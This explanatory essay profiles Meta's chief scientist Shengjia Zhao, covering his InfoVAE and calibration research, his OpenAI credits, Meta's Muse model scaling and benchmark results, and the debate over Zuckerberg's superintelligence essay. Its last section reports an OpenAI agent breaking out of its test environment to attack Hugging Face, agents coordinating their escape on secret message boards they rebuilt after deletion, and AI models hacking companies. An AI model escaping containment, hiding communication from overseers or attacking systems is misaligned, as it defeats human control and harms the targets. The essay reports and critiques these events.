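# Shengjia Zhao: his research, his public statements, and Meta's direction on superintelligence

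## Zhao's research at Stanford and OpenAI, and his role at Meta

Meta named the machine-learning researcher Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in July 2025. MSL, a division founded in mid-2025, builds Meta's most advanced AI models. Zhao earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2022, before moving to Meta. He has said little in public about AI safety, so outsiders can learn how he thinks mostly from his papers. The papers described here predate ChatGPT.

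A language model is a program that predicts text, one fragment of a word at a time. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In the safety document for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) attributes this ability to large-scale RL. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Superintelligence, which Zhao calls "ASI" (artificial superintelligence), is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

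### InfoVAE

Zhao did much of his doctoral work with the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon. Their early papers were about generative models, which learn to produce new examples of some kind of data. One of the standard tools for this in 2017 was the variational autoencoder (VAE).

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a probability distribution $e(z|x)$ over a short list of numbers $z$, the hidden variables, or code. Ideally the code captures something meaningful, such as which digit a person wrote and how far it slants. The decoder goes the other way, from a code to a distribution over images, $g(x|z)$. To make a new image, one draws a code from a simple fixed distribution $\pi(z)$, usually a bell curve, and passes it to the decoder. Training maximises

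$$\operatorname{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e}\big[\log g(x|z)\big]-\operatorname{KL}\big(e(z|x)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big).$$

The first term is large when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Together the terms never exceed $\log g(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives the image, which is why they are called the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO.

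Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, traced two known faults of VAEs to this formula. Averaged over the training data, and up to a constant, the ELBO equals

$$-\operatorname{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim t}\operatorname{KL}\big(e(z|x)\,\|\,g(z|x)\big),$$

where $t(x)$ is the distribution of real images, $g(x)$ is the distribution of the images that the model generates, and $g(z|x)$ is the correct distribution of codes for an image, given the decoder. Neither part can rise above zero. Now suppose the decoder is so flexible that it can reproduce the entire distribution of images from any code whatever. The first part is then zero. Since the code makes no difference to the image, the correct distribution of codes for any given image is just $\pi(z)$, and an encoder that returns $\pi(z)$ every time brings the second part to zero as well. The model has the best possible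 score, and its code contains nothing about the picture.

The other fault is an inaccurate encoder. An image has far more dimensions than its code, so the same error per dimension affects the training objective more on the image side. When a model has limited capacity, training therefore tends to improve the fit to the pixels even if the code becomes less accurate. For a toy dataset of two points, −1 and 1, the paper proves that the ELBO can grow without limit while the encoder's distribution moves infinitely far from the correct one.

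The repair makes both preferences explicit:

$$J=\alpha\, I(x;z)-\lambda\operatorname{KL}\big(e(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e}\operatorname{KL}\big(e(x|z)\,\|\,g(x|z)\big).$$

Here $e(z)$ is the distribution of codes across the whole dataset, $e(x|z)$ is the distribution of real images that share a code, and $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Setting $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0$ gives the ELBO. A larger $\lambda$ corrects the imbalance between pixels and code, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards the model for using the code.

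It is easier to see why this works after some algebra, which turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(x|z)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{KL}\big(e(z|x)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big)-(\lambda+\alpha-1)\operatorname{KL}\big(e(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big).$$

The middle term pulls the code of each image towards $\pi(z)$. At $\alpha=1$ this term vanishes, and what remains requires only that the codes taken together resemble $\pi(z)$, so different images can have different codes.

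Zhao and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a very flexible decoder. A classifier using the ordinary VAE's codes identified digits no better than random guessing, while the best InfoVAE variant produced informative codes. That variant also fitted unseen digits slightly better, scoring 80.76 against 82.75 (lower is better). Another model, PixelRNN, had already reached 79.2, so the main argument for InfoVAE was that it learned useful codes.

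The paper is about representation learning. It describes a system that scores perfectly on its training objective but fails at what its designers wanted, and it proposes a better formula as the fix. Calling it early alignment research would be a stretch, even though alignment researchers study similar failures.

### Calibration

The calibration papers relate more closely to trust. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. The forecaster is calibrated at 70%. But suppose 500 of the events concern men and 500 concern women, and that 450 of the men's events happen and 250 of the women's. The forecast is 20 percentage points too low for men, whose true rate is 90%, and 20 points too high for women, whose true rate is 50%, but a test of all 1,000 events together detects neither error.

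Requiring calibration for each group separately means listing the groups in advance, and some groups depend on facts that nobody recorded. In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) went to the extreme and required calibration for each individual. They worked with numerical outcomes, such as a crime rate or a credit score, where each forecast is a full probability distribution. Average calibration means that, across the population, outcomes fall below the forecast's median half the time, below its 10th percentile a tenth of the time, and so on. Individual calibration requires the same for every input.

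Nobody can verify this for an ordinary forecaster, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Each individual normally appears in the data only once, and one outcome reveals almost nothing about a distribution. The paper proves that for any test based on a finite dataset, and any fixed forecaster with some chance of passing it, there is another possible state of the world in which that forecaster is badly miscalibrated for almost everyone but is at least as likely to pass.

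Their way out was to randomise the forecast. The forecaster draws a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards a distribution $\bar{h}[x,r]$ that satisfies

$$\bar{h}[x,r](y)=r,$$

which means that the forecast puts a fraction $r$ of its probability below the actual outcome $y$. If $r$ is 0.3, the outcome should sit at the 30% mark; if $r$ is 0.8, at the 80% mark. Because $r$ is random, the forecast is not consistently too high or too low for anyone. One outcome per person is enough to check the condition, so it can serve as a training objective.

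A forecaster can meet the condition trivially with uninformative forecasts, so the training objective also includes a term for sharpness, meaning how tightly the forecast concentrates around the truth. On public data about neighbourhood crime rates, putting more weight on calibration reduced the error for the worst-served fifth of the test set but made the forecasts less sharp. The usual remedy, a correction applied after training, improved average calibration but did not help the worst groups.

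Zhao and colleagues also simulated a bank that approves customers based on their predicted creditworthiness. The individually calibrated forecaster earned the bank less than the standard one when customers applied at random, but more when they applied strategically, exploiting the bank's mistakes.

However, the guarantee holds over the random draws, so averaging them into one fixed forecast destroys it. An applicant who is denied a loan because of an unlucky draw may not feel better off than one who is denied because of a fixed error, but the errors no longer fall on the same people. The method suits cases where the outcome is nearly determined but the forecaster doesn't know it. When the outcome is inherently random, the forecasts lose a lot of sharpness.

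A year later Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, started from the person who has to act on a forecast. Their example is a hospital that buys a skin-disease classifier from a company that knows nothing about the hospital's treatments or the cost of its mistakes. Full calibration would mean that, among patients who receive any given set of probabilities, the diseases really occur in those proportions. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, and so does the data needed to check them. But the hospital chooses between a handful of actions. The paper therefore requires only that, for every decision-maker with at most a fixed number $K$ of options, the expected loss under the forecast equals the real one:

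$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(x)}\big[c(a(f(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim t(x)}\big[c(a(f(x)),y)\big].$$

The outcomes $y$ come from the forecast $f(x)$ on the left side and from the true probabilities $t(x)$ on the right. Both sides are averages over all patients $x$. The loss function $c$ gives the loss from each action under each outcome, and $a$ is the rule that picks an action from the forecast. The hospital is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well by treating the forecast as correct as by using a rule designed for a different loss function, and it knows in advance the average loss from its decisions.

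The algorithm that achieves this searches for the division of forecasts into $K$ regions with the largest average errors, shifts the forecasts in each region to cancel those errors, and repeats. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of classes and actions. On a dataset of skin lesions in seven categories, where the decision was whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration and nearly matched it afterward. Accuracy also rose by 0.4 percentage points. The method also helped, though less, on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark with 1,000 categories.

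*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even if it needs few samples. In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues had used gradient descent to approximate the search it requires. They also said plainly that the guarantee covers the hospital's average over many people and that the hospital cannot extend it to any one of them, which matters more to patients than the computational limit. They warned that misusing the results could lead to unjustified claims about how trustworthy a prediction is.

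### What OpenAI credits him with

OpenAI publishes lists of contributors to some of its models, and the amount of detail varies widely. Its November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT acknowledges twelve people in a single list, without giving their roles. John Schulman and Barret Zoph come first, and the other ten, ending with Zhao, are in alphabetical order by first name, so his position doesn't indicate his rank.

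The credits for GPT-4, released in March 2023, are much more specific. OpenAI lists Zhao as "reward model lead", one of 23 core contributors to reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment. A reward model is a second model, trained on human judgements of answers, whose scores steer the language model during RL. It is central to turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI also credits Zhao for the flagship training runs in RL and alignment, the infrastructure for using models to grade other models, and evaluations of ChatGPT. He is not on the lists for pretraining, model safety or refusals.

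OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions was well calibrated after pretraining, but that later training, which included RL on human feedback, made the calibration considerably worse. Zhao, who had spent years researching calibration, had a leading role in that later training. It also made the model much better at resisting common misconceptions. What Zhao thought of this tradeoff is not known.

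OpenAI lists Zhao as one of eight leads of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model released in July 2024. For o1, the reasoning model that followed in September, OpenAI lists him among 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, again in alphabetical order. A separate group of seven has the leadership credits, and Zhao is not on any of the o1 safety lists.

His part in GPT-4.1, o3 and synthetic data (training data that models generate) is harder to establish. None of these credits covers GPT-4.1 or o3. Press coverage links him to the o-series as a whole, which includes o3, but that is weaker evidence than a credit from OpenAI. Among GPT-4's core contributors, the credit for synthetic data went to a colleague, Rapha Gontijo-Lopes.

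The press mostly called Zhao a "co-creator", or something close to it. VentureBeat used the term for his role in GPT-4, and Verdict called him one of ChatGPT's creators. NDTV's *From OpenAI To Meta* says he co-created both while at OpenAI "from 2022 to 2023", but his 2024 credits contradict those dates. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* is more informative, and mentions ChatGPT's first training pipeline, core training methods for GPT-4 and the o-series of reasoning models. "Co-creator" is not exactly wrong, but it suggests a much smaller group than the hundreds of people in the GPT-4 credits.

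Even a detailed contributor list doesn't show whose idea something was, how much work each person did, or who argued for what in meetings. It is especially poor evidence of people's opinions. Zhao's absence from the safety lists reflects how OpenAI divided the credit, and doesn't show how much he cared about safety. Safety work also overlaps with the other work on o1. OpenAI presents the model's reasoning as a safety gain in itself, because o1 can reason about the company's safety rules before it responds to a risky request.

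### Chief scientist at Meta

Zuckerberg announced the appointment on Threads, Meta's social network, on 25 July 2025. Verdict quotes him as saying Zhao would set the lab's research agenda. He also credited Zhao with a "new scaling paradigm". Zhao replied with a short post about building artificial superintelligence and aligning it "to empower people".

Zhao's reporting line changed within a month, at least on paper. In July, The Decoder described him as reporting to Zuckerberg and working with Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, whom Meta had brought in as chief AI officer. In August, Meta moved its whole AI organisation into MSL and split it into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure. According to Fortune (2025), all four group leaders would report to Wang, including Zhao, who would lead research as chief scientist, and Nat Friedman, the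 former head of GitHub, who would lead products and applied research. Wang told staff in an email that the new structure would help Meta reach superintelligence faster over the long term.

As chief scientist, Zhao is responsible for the direction of research, but Wang and Zuckerberg are above him and decide what Meta does with it. Their statements about Meta's goals are therefore not evidence of what Zhao believes, and his title does not show that he controls releases or safety policy.

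Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), which also reports a warning from Meta's finance chief that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The research leadership below Wang had grown. In June, Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice president of AI research, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). Song wants AI to augment people, and considers many benchmarks irrelevant to companies that are struggling to show a return on their spending. Her title appears to overlap with Zhao's, and the titles alone do not show how the two divide the work.

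Luke Metz, a former colleague of Zhao's who is also on the ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 lists, joined MSL in August. He had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

Neither of the new arrivals took the title of chief scientist, but this doesn't confirm that Zhao still has it. The reports that place him in the post date from July and August 2025, so his tenure as of December 2026 is only a reasonable assumption.

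## How Meta Superintelligence Labs scales its models

Very little is publicly known about Zhao's own views on scaling, efficiency and evaluation. His post of 25 July 2025, which VentureBeat quotes, mentions none of them. Most public information about how his laboratory scales its models comes from Meta's technical posts.

The phrase "new scaling paradigm" comes from Zhao's superiors, Zuckerberg and Wang, and neither explained it. Zuckerberg used it when he announced Zhao's appointment. Wang wrote the same day that Zhao had "most recently pioneered a new scaling paradigm in his research", in a post reproduced by the blog uppdates4you (2025). The news site American Bazaar guessed that Zuckerberg meant OpenAI's o1, which is the most natural reading. OpenAI had improved its earlier models largely by scaling up pretraining, but with o1 it also scaled up RL and the time the model spends thinking.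 However, "most recently" could refer to unpublished work. If the phrase means o1, Zhao shares the credit with the 20 other foundational contributors.

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta describes three "scaling axes", or ways to use more computation to make a model better: pretraining, RL and test-time reasoning, which the model does before it answers.

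### Pretraining

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from the computing power that goes into training it. A common form is

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model predicts text well, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. Researchers train a series of small models with the same recipe, choose $E$, $A$ and $b$ to fit the results, and extend the curve to sizes they have not yet tried.

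Here is an example with invented numbers and $E$ set to zero. Training runs of 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8, so the curve predicts a loss of about 2.05 at 1,000 units. If an older model took 20,000 units to reach the same loss, the new recipe needs a twentieth of the compute.

Meta made this kind of comparison after nine months of changes to its models' architecture, optimisation methods and data selection. It found that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Muse Spark itself may still have taken more than a tenth of Maverick's compute to train, because Meta could have used the saved compute to make a better model.

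Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because Meta did not disclose the model's size, the amount of training data or the total compute. Extrapolation also adds some uncertainty. Scaling curves are shallow, so a small error in the loss becomes a larger error in the compute. If the loss at 1,000 units in the example turned out 2% higher than predicted, the new recipe would need about 23% more compute to match the old model, which would reduce a tenfold saving to about eightfold.

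The choice of Maverick matters more. The Llama family had a "middling reception" from users and on independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and a tenfold efficiency gain is easier to achieve over a weak model than a strong one. Meta also says that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models (models that have only gone through pretraining) "available for comparison". That is a better comparison, but it probably leaves out the strongest rivals, whose developers keep their base models private.

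Llama 4 also damaged Meta's credibility on benchmarks. Meta launched the family on 5 April 2025 as its "most advanced models yet", as Understanding AI recalls. It advertised a high rank for its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released to the public later ranked much lower. Rumours also spread that Meta had trained its models on test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, said was "simply not true". This happened before MSL existed and before Zhao joined Meta. It isn't evidence against the Muse results, though it is a good reason to look for independent tests of the Muse models.

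### Reinforcement learning

For RL, Meta reports two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}16=1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

With a 10% chance per try, this gives $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

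Models with the same pass@1 on a set of problems can have very different pass@16 scores. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is 81%. If it instead always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, both scores are 10%. RL can push a model towards this second pattern because it rewards approaches that already work and may narrow the range of approaches the model tries.

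Meta found that both measures rose during Muse Spark's training, and concluded that RL had made the model more reliable "without compromising reasoning diversity". The result is evidence against severe narrowing, but pass@16 can rise even if the model's approaches don't vary. If the model gets better at one method and its chance of success per try goes from 10% to 20%, pass@16 rises from 81% to 97%.

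The growth was log-linear, meaning that the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps was multiplied by a given factor. A hypothetical model might score 40% after 100 steps, 50% after 1,000 and 60% after 10,000. Meta has reason to be pleased, since large-scale RL is notoriously unstable and steady growth makes planning easier. But each further ten points in this example takes ten times as many steps as the last ten, and the line must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%. Meta plotted steps rather than computation, and a step takes more computation if the model's answers get longer.

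These gains were on the training problems, which a model could in principle memorise, so Meta also tested Muse Spark on problems kept out of training. Accuracy rose smoothly there too. This is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence of general ability, since held-out problems can be of the same kind as the training problems. It also doesn't cover qualities that the scoring procedure fails to measure. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark still had gaps in coding and in long agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps.

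### Test-time reasoning

A model that thinks for longer usually does better on hard problems, but each extra token (a fragment of text) costs money and makes the user wait. Meta wants to serve billions of people, so during RL it rewarded correct answers and penalised thinking time. It hasn't published the formula. A simple version would be

$$R=100\,c-\lambda T,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 1, going from 4,000 tokens to 10,000 costs six points, so it is only worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than six percentage points.

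On some tests, including the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, this produced three phases. The model first improved by thinking longer. Then, in a phase Meta calls "thought compression", it solved problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. A plausible explanation is that long reasoning is worthwhile while accuracy is rising quickly, cutting waste helps more once accuracy levels off, and extra tokens become worthwhile again once the model uses each of them well. A summary on the news aggregator daily.dev credits thought compression with the tenfold saving over Maverick, but Meta attributes that saving to pretraining.

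Meta's other technique is to run several agents in parallel. Four agents thinking for five minutes use about as much computation as one agent thinking for twenty, but the user waits a quarter as long. Meta found that parallel agents gave better results than a single agent with a comparable delay. It offers this as "Contemplating mode", which scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many fields. *Life After Llama*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described the approach as part of a trend towards coordinating many agents "rather than training ever-larger single models". Meta, however, ended up using parallel agents in addition to larger models.

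Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company to which Meta gave early access, reports in *Muse Spark* (2026) that the model used 58 million output tokens to complete the company's set of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million and GPT-5.4 used 120 million, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used only 57 million. Muse Spark's relatively low token use fits Meta's account of thought compression, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that compression.

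Later releases used reasoning less sparingly. Muse Spark 1.3, released in September, has a "max" setting that did 62% more reasoning than the setting below it on GDPval-AA v2, a test of realistic office work. The max setting scored 45 rating points higher on that test (1,754 against 1,709) but only one point higher on the overall index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

### The scaling ladder

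Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on its "scaling ladder". According to Fortune (2026), each generation validates the last before Meta trains a bigger one. In the invented example above, the next step would be the 1,000-unit model. If its loss is near 2.05, the recipe has held up and Meta can try 10,000 units. A loss of 2.3 would mean Meta has found a problem while it is still fairly cheap to fix.

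The ladder does less to limit the cost of data centres, which Meta has to order long before it knows how good the models will be. Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, according to daily.dev. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes a three-year plan to spend over $600 billion in the United States. In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion. He said of that moment, "We haven't seen the models yet," and recalled that he had asked Wang whether it was going to work.

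The first results were good. Muse Spark placed fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks, with a score of 52. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 when it came out. Part of that jump is because Maverick was not a reasoning model, so the comparison is weak evidence about pretraining alone. Muse Spark's results were also uneven. daily.dev reports that it led on HealthBench Hard, a difficult medical test, but scored 42.5 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where its main rivals scored about 76. On an earlier version of GDPval-AA, it had a rating of 1,427, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

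Meta then released three updates in three months. These look like refinements of the first step on the ladder, because Meta called Muse Wonder, which came out in October, the "next step".

| Release (2026) | Model | Index score at release | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Nine points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max, limited preview) | 62 | Four points behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
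| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

The scores in the table are not on one scale, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. By July the original Muse Spark scored only 43, and Muse Spark 1.1 had gained eight points on it in three months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The update looks slightly worse in the table because the original's score there comes from earlier tests. Comparing each model with the leader at the time is more informative, and by that measure Meta was catching up.

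Meta claimed that Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). The independent results put it level with GPT-5.4 and well short of the newest models. Its price was more impressive, with Artificial Analysis estimating a cost of $0.26 per index task, against $0.89 for GPT-5.4. The model improved most where Meta had admitted weakness. Its rating for office work rose from 1,144 to 1,376, and its coding score rose from 59 to 71.

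A further gain came from the model answering fewer questions. On a test of factual knowledge, it attempted 82% of questions instead of 95%. Its hallucination rate fell from 73% to 38%, while its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. Muse Spark 1.2 continued the pattern in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 67% of the questions and hallucinated less, but was right slightly less often. Knowing when not to trust a prediction is close to the subject of Zhao's calibration papers, but this is not evidence that he contributed to the change.

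### Muse Wonder and the current ranking

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. Both start from larger base models than Muse Spark did. Meta again does not state their sizes in the post.

A common complaint about benchmarks is that developers can train for the test. To address this, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on two groups of tasks, one representing what it had focused on in training after the pretraining stage and the other consisting of tasks it had not targeted. Giving either model more time to think improved its results on both groups. But at a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes this to later training carrying over better when the base model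 is larger and stronger.

This is a more demanding check than April's held-out problems because the tasks are a different kind from those in training. Still, Meta chose the tasks and compared only two models, which may differ in more than their base. The result supports the case for building bigger models but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

Meta's MemoryBench result for Muse Wonder is harder to use as evidence. The model scored 85.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 81.4. But the benchmark is internal to Meta, and Meta's description of it omits the number of items, as the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot notes in *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026).

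Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, tying Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beating GPT-6 Astra by three points, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Muse Wonder cost $4 per million input tokens, more than three times the price of Muse Spark 1.3. *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, also calls the models competitive but says their pricing and Meta's lack of support for businesses hold them back.

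Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which are much harder to train for. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full, if the ranking included it, had dropped to 50 or below. One would expect such a drop if Meta had tuned its models towards public benchmarks, but the rebuilt index also gives different weights to the various kinds of work and no longer includes GDPval-AA, where the Muse Spark models had improved quickly. The overall scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

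By late November the leaders had moved further ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page shows that Meta's model, which had scored 62 in September, scored 37 on the new tests, below the median of 44 for comparable models. Meta remained competitive on price. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies with models on the cost frontier, where no other model scores higher for the same price or less.

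## What Zhao and Meta say superintelligence is for

Zhao's only known public statement about superintelligence is the Threads post he wrote when Zuckerberg announced his appointment. In the post, which VentureBeat quotes in full, Zhao said he was excited about the role and looked forward to "building asi and aligning it to empower people" with his new team.

Zhao intends to build ASI, treats alignment as part of the job, and names a purpose, but he leaves open most of what an alignment researcher would ask next. He doesn't specify whether "people" means each individual user or humanity as a whole. The two can conflict, since an assistant that helps a landlord outwit a tenant empowers only the landlord. Zhao also gives no method or timetable, and he doesn't say what he would do if ASI became possible before anyone knew how to align it.

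He does not appear to have spoken publicly since then about the goals of superintelligence, its risks, regulation or a pause. The fuller statements all come from his superiors.

### Personal superintelligence

On 30 July 2025, five days after Zhao's post, Zuckerberg published Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He proposed directing it towards personal superintelligence, an assistant that knows its user well and helps with whatever the user values, from creating things to being a better friend. He expected people's main computers to become glasses and other devices that see and hear what their users see and hear.

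Zuckerberg contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, whom he did not name. He wrote that they wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, which would leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

Zuckerberg spends two sentences of the letter on safety, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it open sourced. He does not mention alignment, so Zhao's post is more explicit on that point. Both men write about empowering people, and Zhao may simply have been using the company's language.

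### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He argues that people make different trade-offs on important issues, and no technology can satisfy opposing interests at once. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its developers built it. In a democracy, he argues, people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He concludes that the best way to make superintelligence safe is to give it to everyone.

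He supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill or money. A single owner of superintelligent hacking tools could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to secure every system.

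The courtroom is a favourable case because it has a judge and fixed rules, but even there the argument holds only if both sides have equally good lawyers. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but also an auction for people who want to buy more computing power. Meta's Muse assistant, released in September, already has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. The richer litigant would still have the better lawyer, though the gap might be smaller than it is now.

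On hacking, Zuckerberg is optimistic mainly because he expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. That helps, but defenders have to protect everything, including old equipment that nobody maintains, because an attacker needs only one weakness. Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need urgent work. He proposes that leading labs provide the US government with technical staff and intermediate training checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in training) so that officials could find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the finished model.

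He prefers this to a fixed review period before release because he thinks even a month's delay could endanger America's lead over foreign labs. He acknowledges that more time may be safer when the lead is longer than a few months. Under this plan, the government might miss abilities that emerge late in training, because a checkpoint can be less capable than the finished model.

He is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that there are few precedents, and that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but this has rarely become a serious problem. He would restrict physical materials before knowledge and speed up the approval of new treatments. He would also change strategy if harmful examples began to appear, but that could be too late if the first one were a pandemic.

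Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what people tell their agents. This would protect users from surveillance. But he also says labs should help the police identify people who misuse their models, and the private mode would make that harder for Meta.

### Control over the systems themselves

Spreading superintelligence widely might stop one company or government from dominating the rest, but it is less clear how it would stop the AI systems from escaping everyone's control. Casey Newton raises this objection in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He thinks Zuckerberg has turned safety into a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether anyone can control the technology. Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals.

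Newton cited a recent attack by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. OpenAI then reported that its agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards, and had rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. Newton sees no case for improving agents faster while also giving them to more people if labs struggle to contain them even in tests. Zuckerberg cites the same incident to defend open models, because they helped to patch the vulnerabilities. Both points can be true, but patching the vulnerabilities afterward does not show that anyone could have controlled the agent.

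Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause and to steer developers towards AI tools that people can control.

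Zuckerberg calls loss of control "the ultimate question" about the balance of power. He argues that many agents with different owners, preferably built on models from several labs, would check one another as competitors do in a market. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is that labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

This works only if the agents stay loyal to their owners, which the critics doubt. Agents that run on the same model could also fail in the same way at the same time, and a billion of them would then be little better as a check than one. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open source is important, but says that only Meta will benefit if everyone uses systems that Meta designed.

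Zuckerberg expects personal agents to be loyal because people will not trust an agent that acts against them. He infers that if billions of people are using and scrutinising these agents, developers must have aligned them with individuals' interests. This is the weakest step in the essay, because users notice frequent, visible failures but are much less likely to catch rare ones, or an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. People also keep using products that may be bad for them. Newton cites Meta's own social media apps, which are hugely profitable even as four US states seek $1.4 trillion in penalties from the company.

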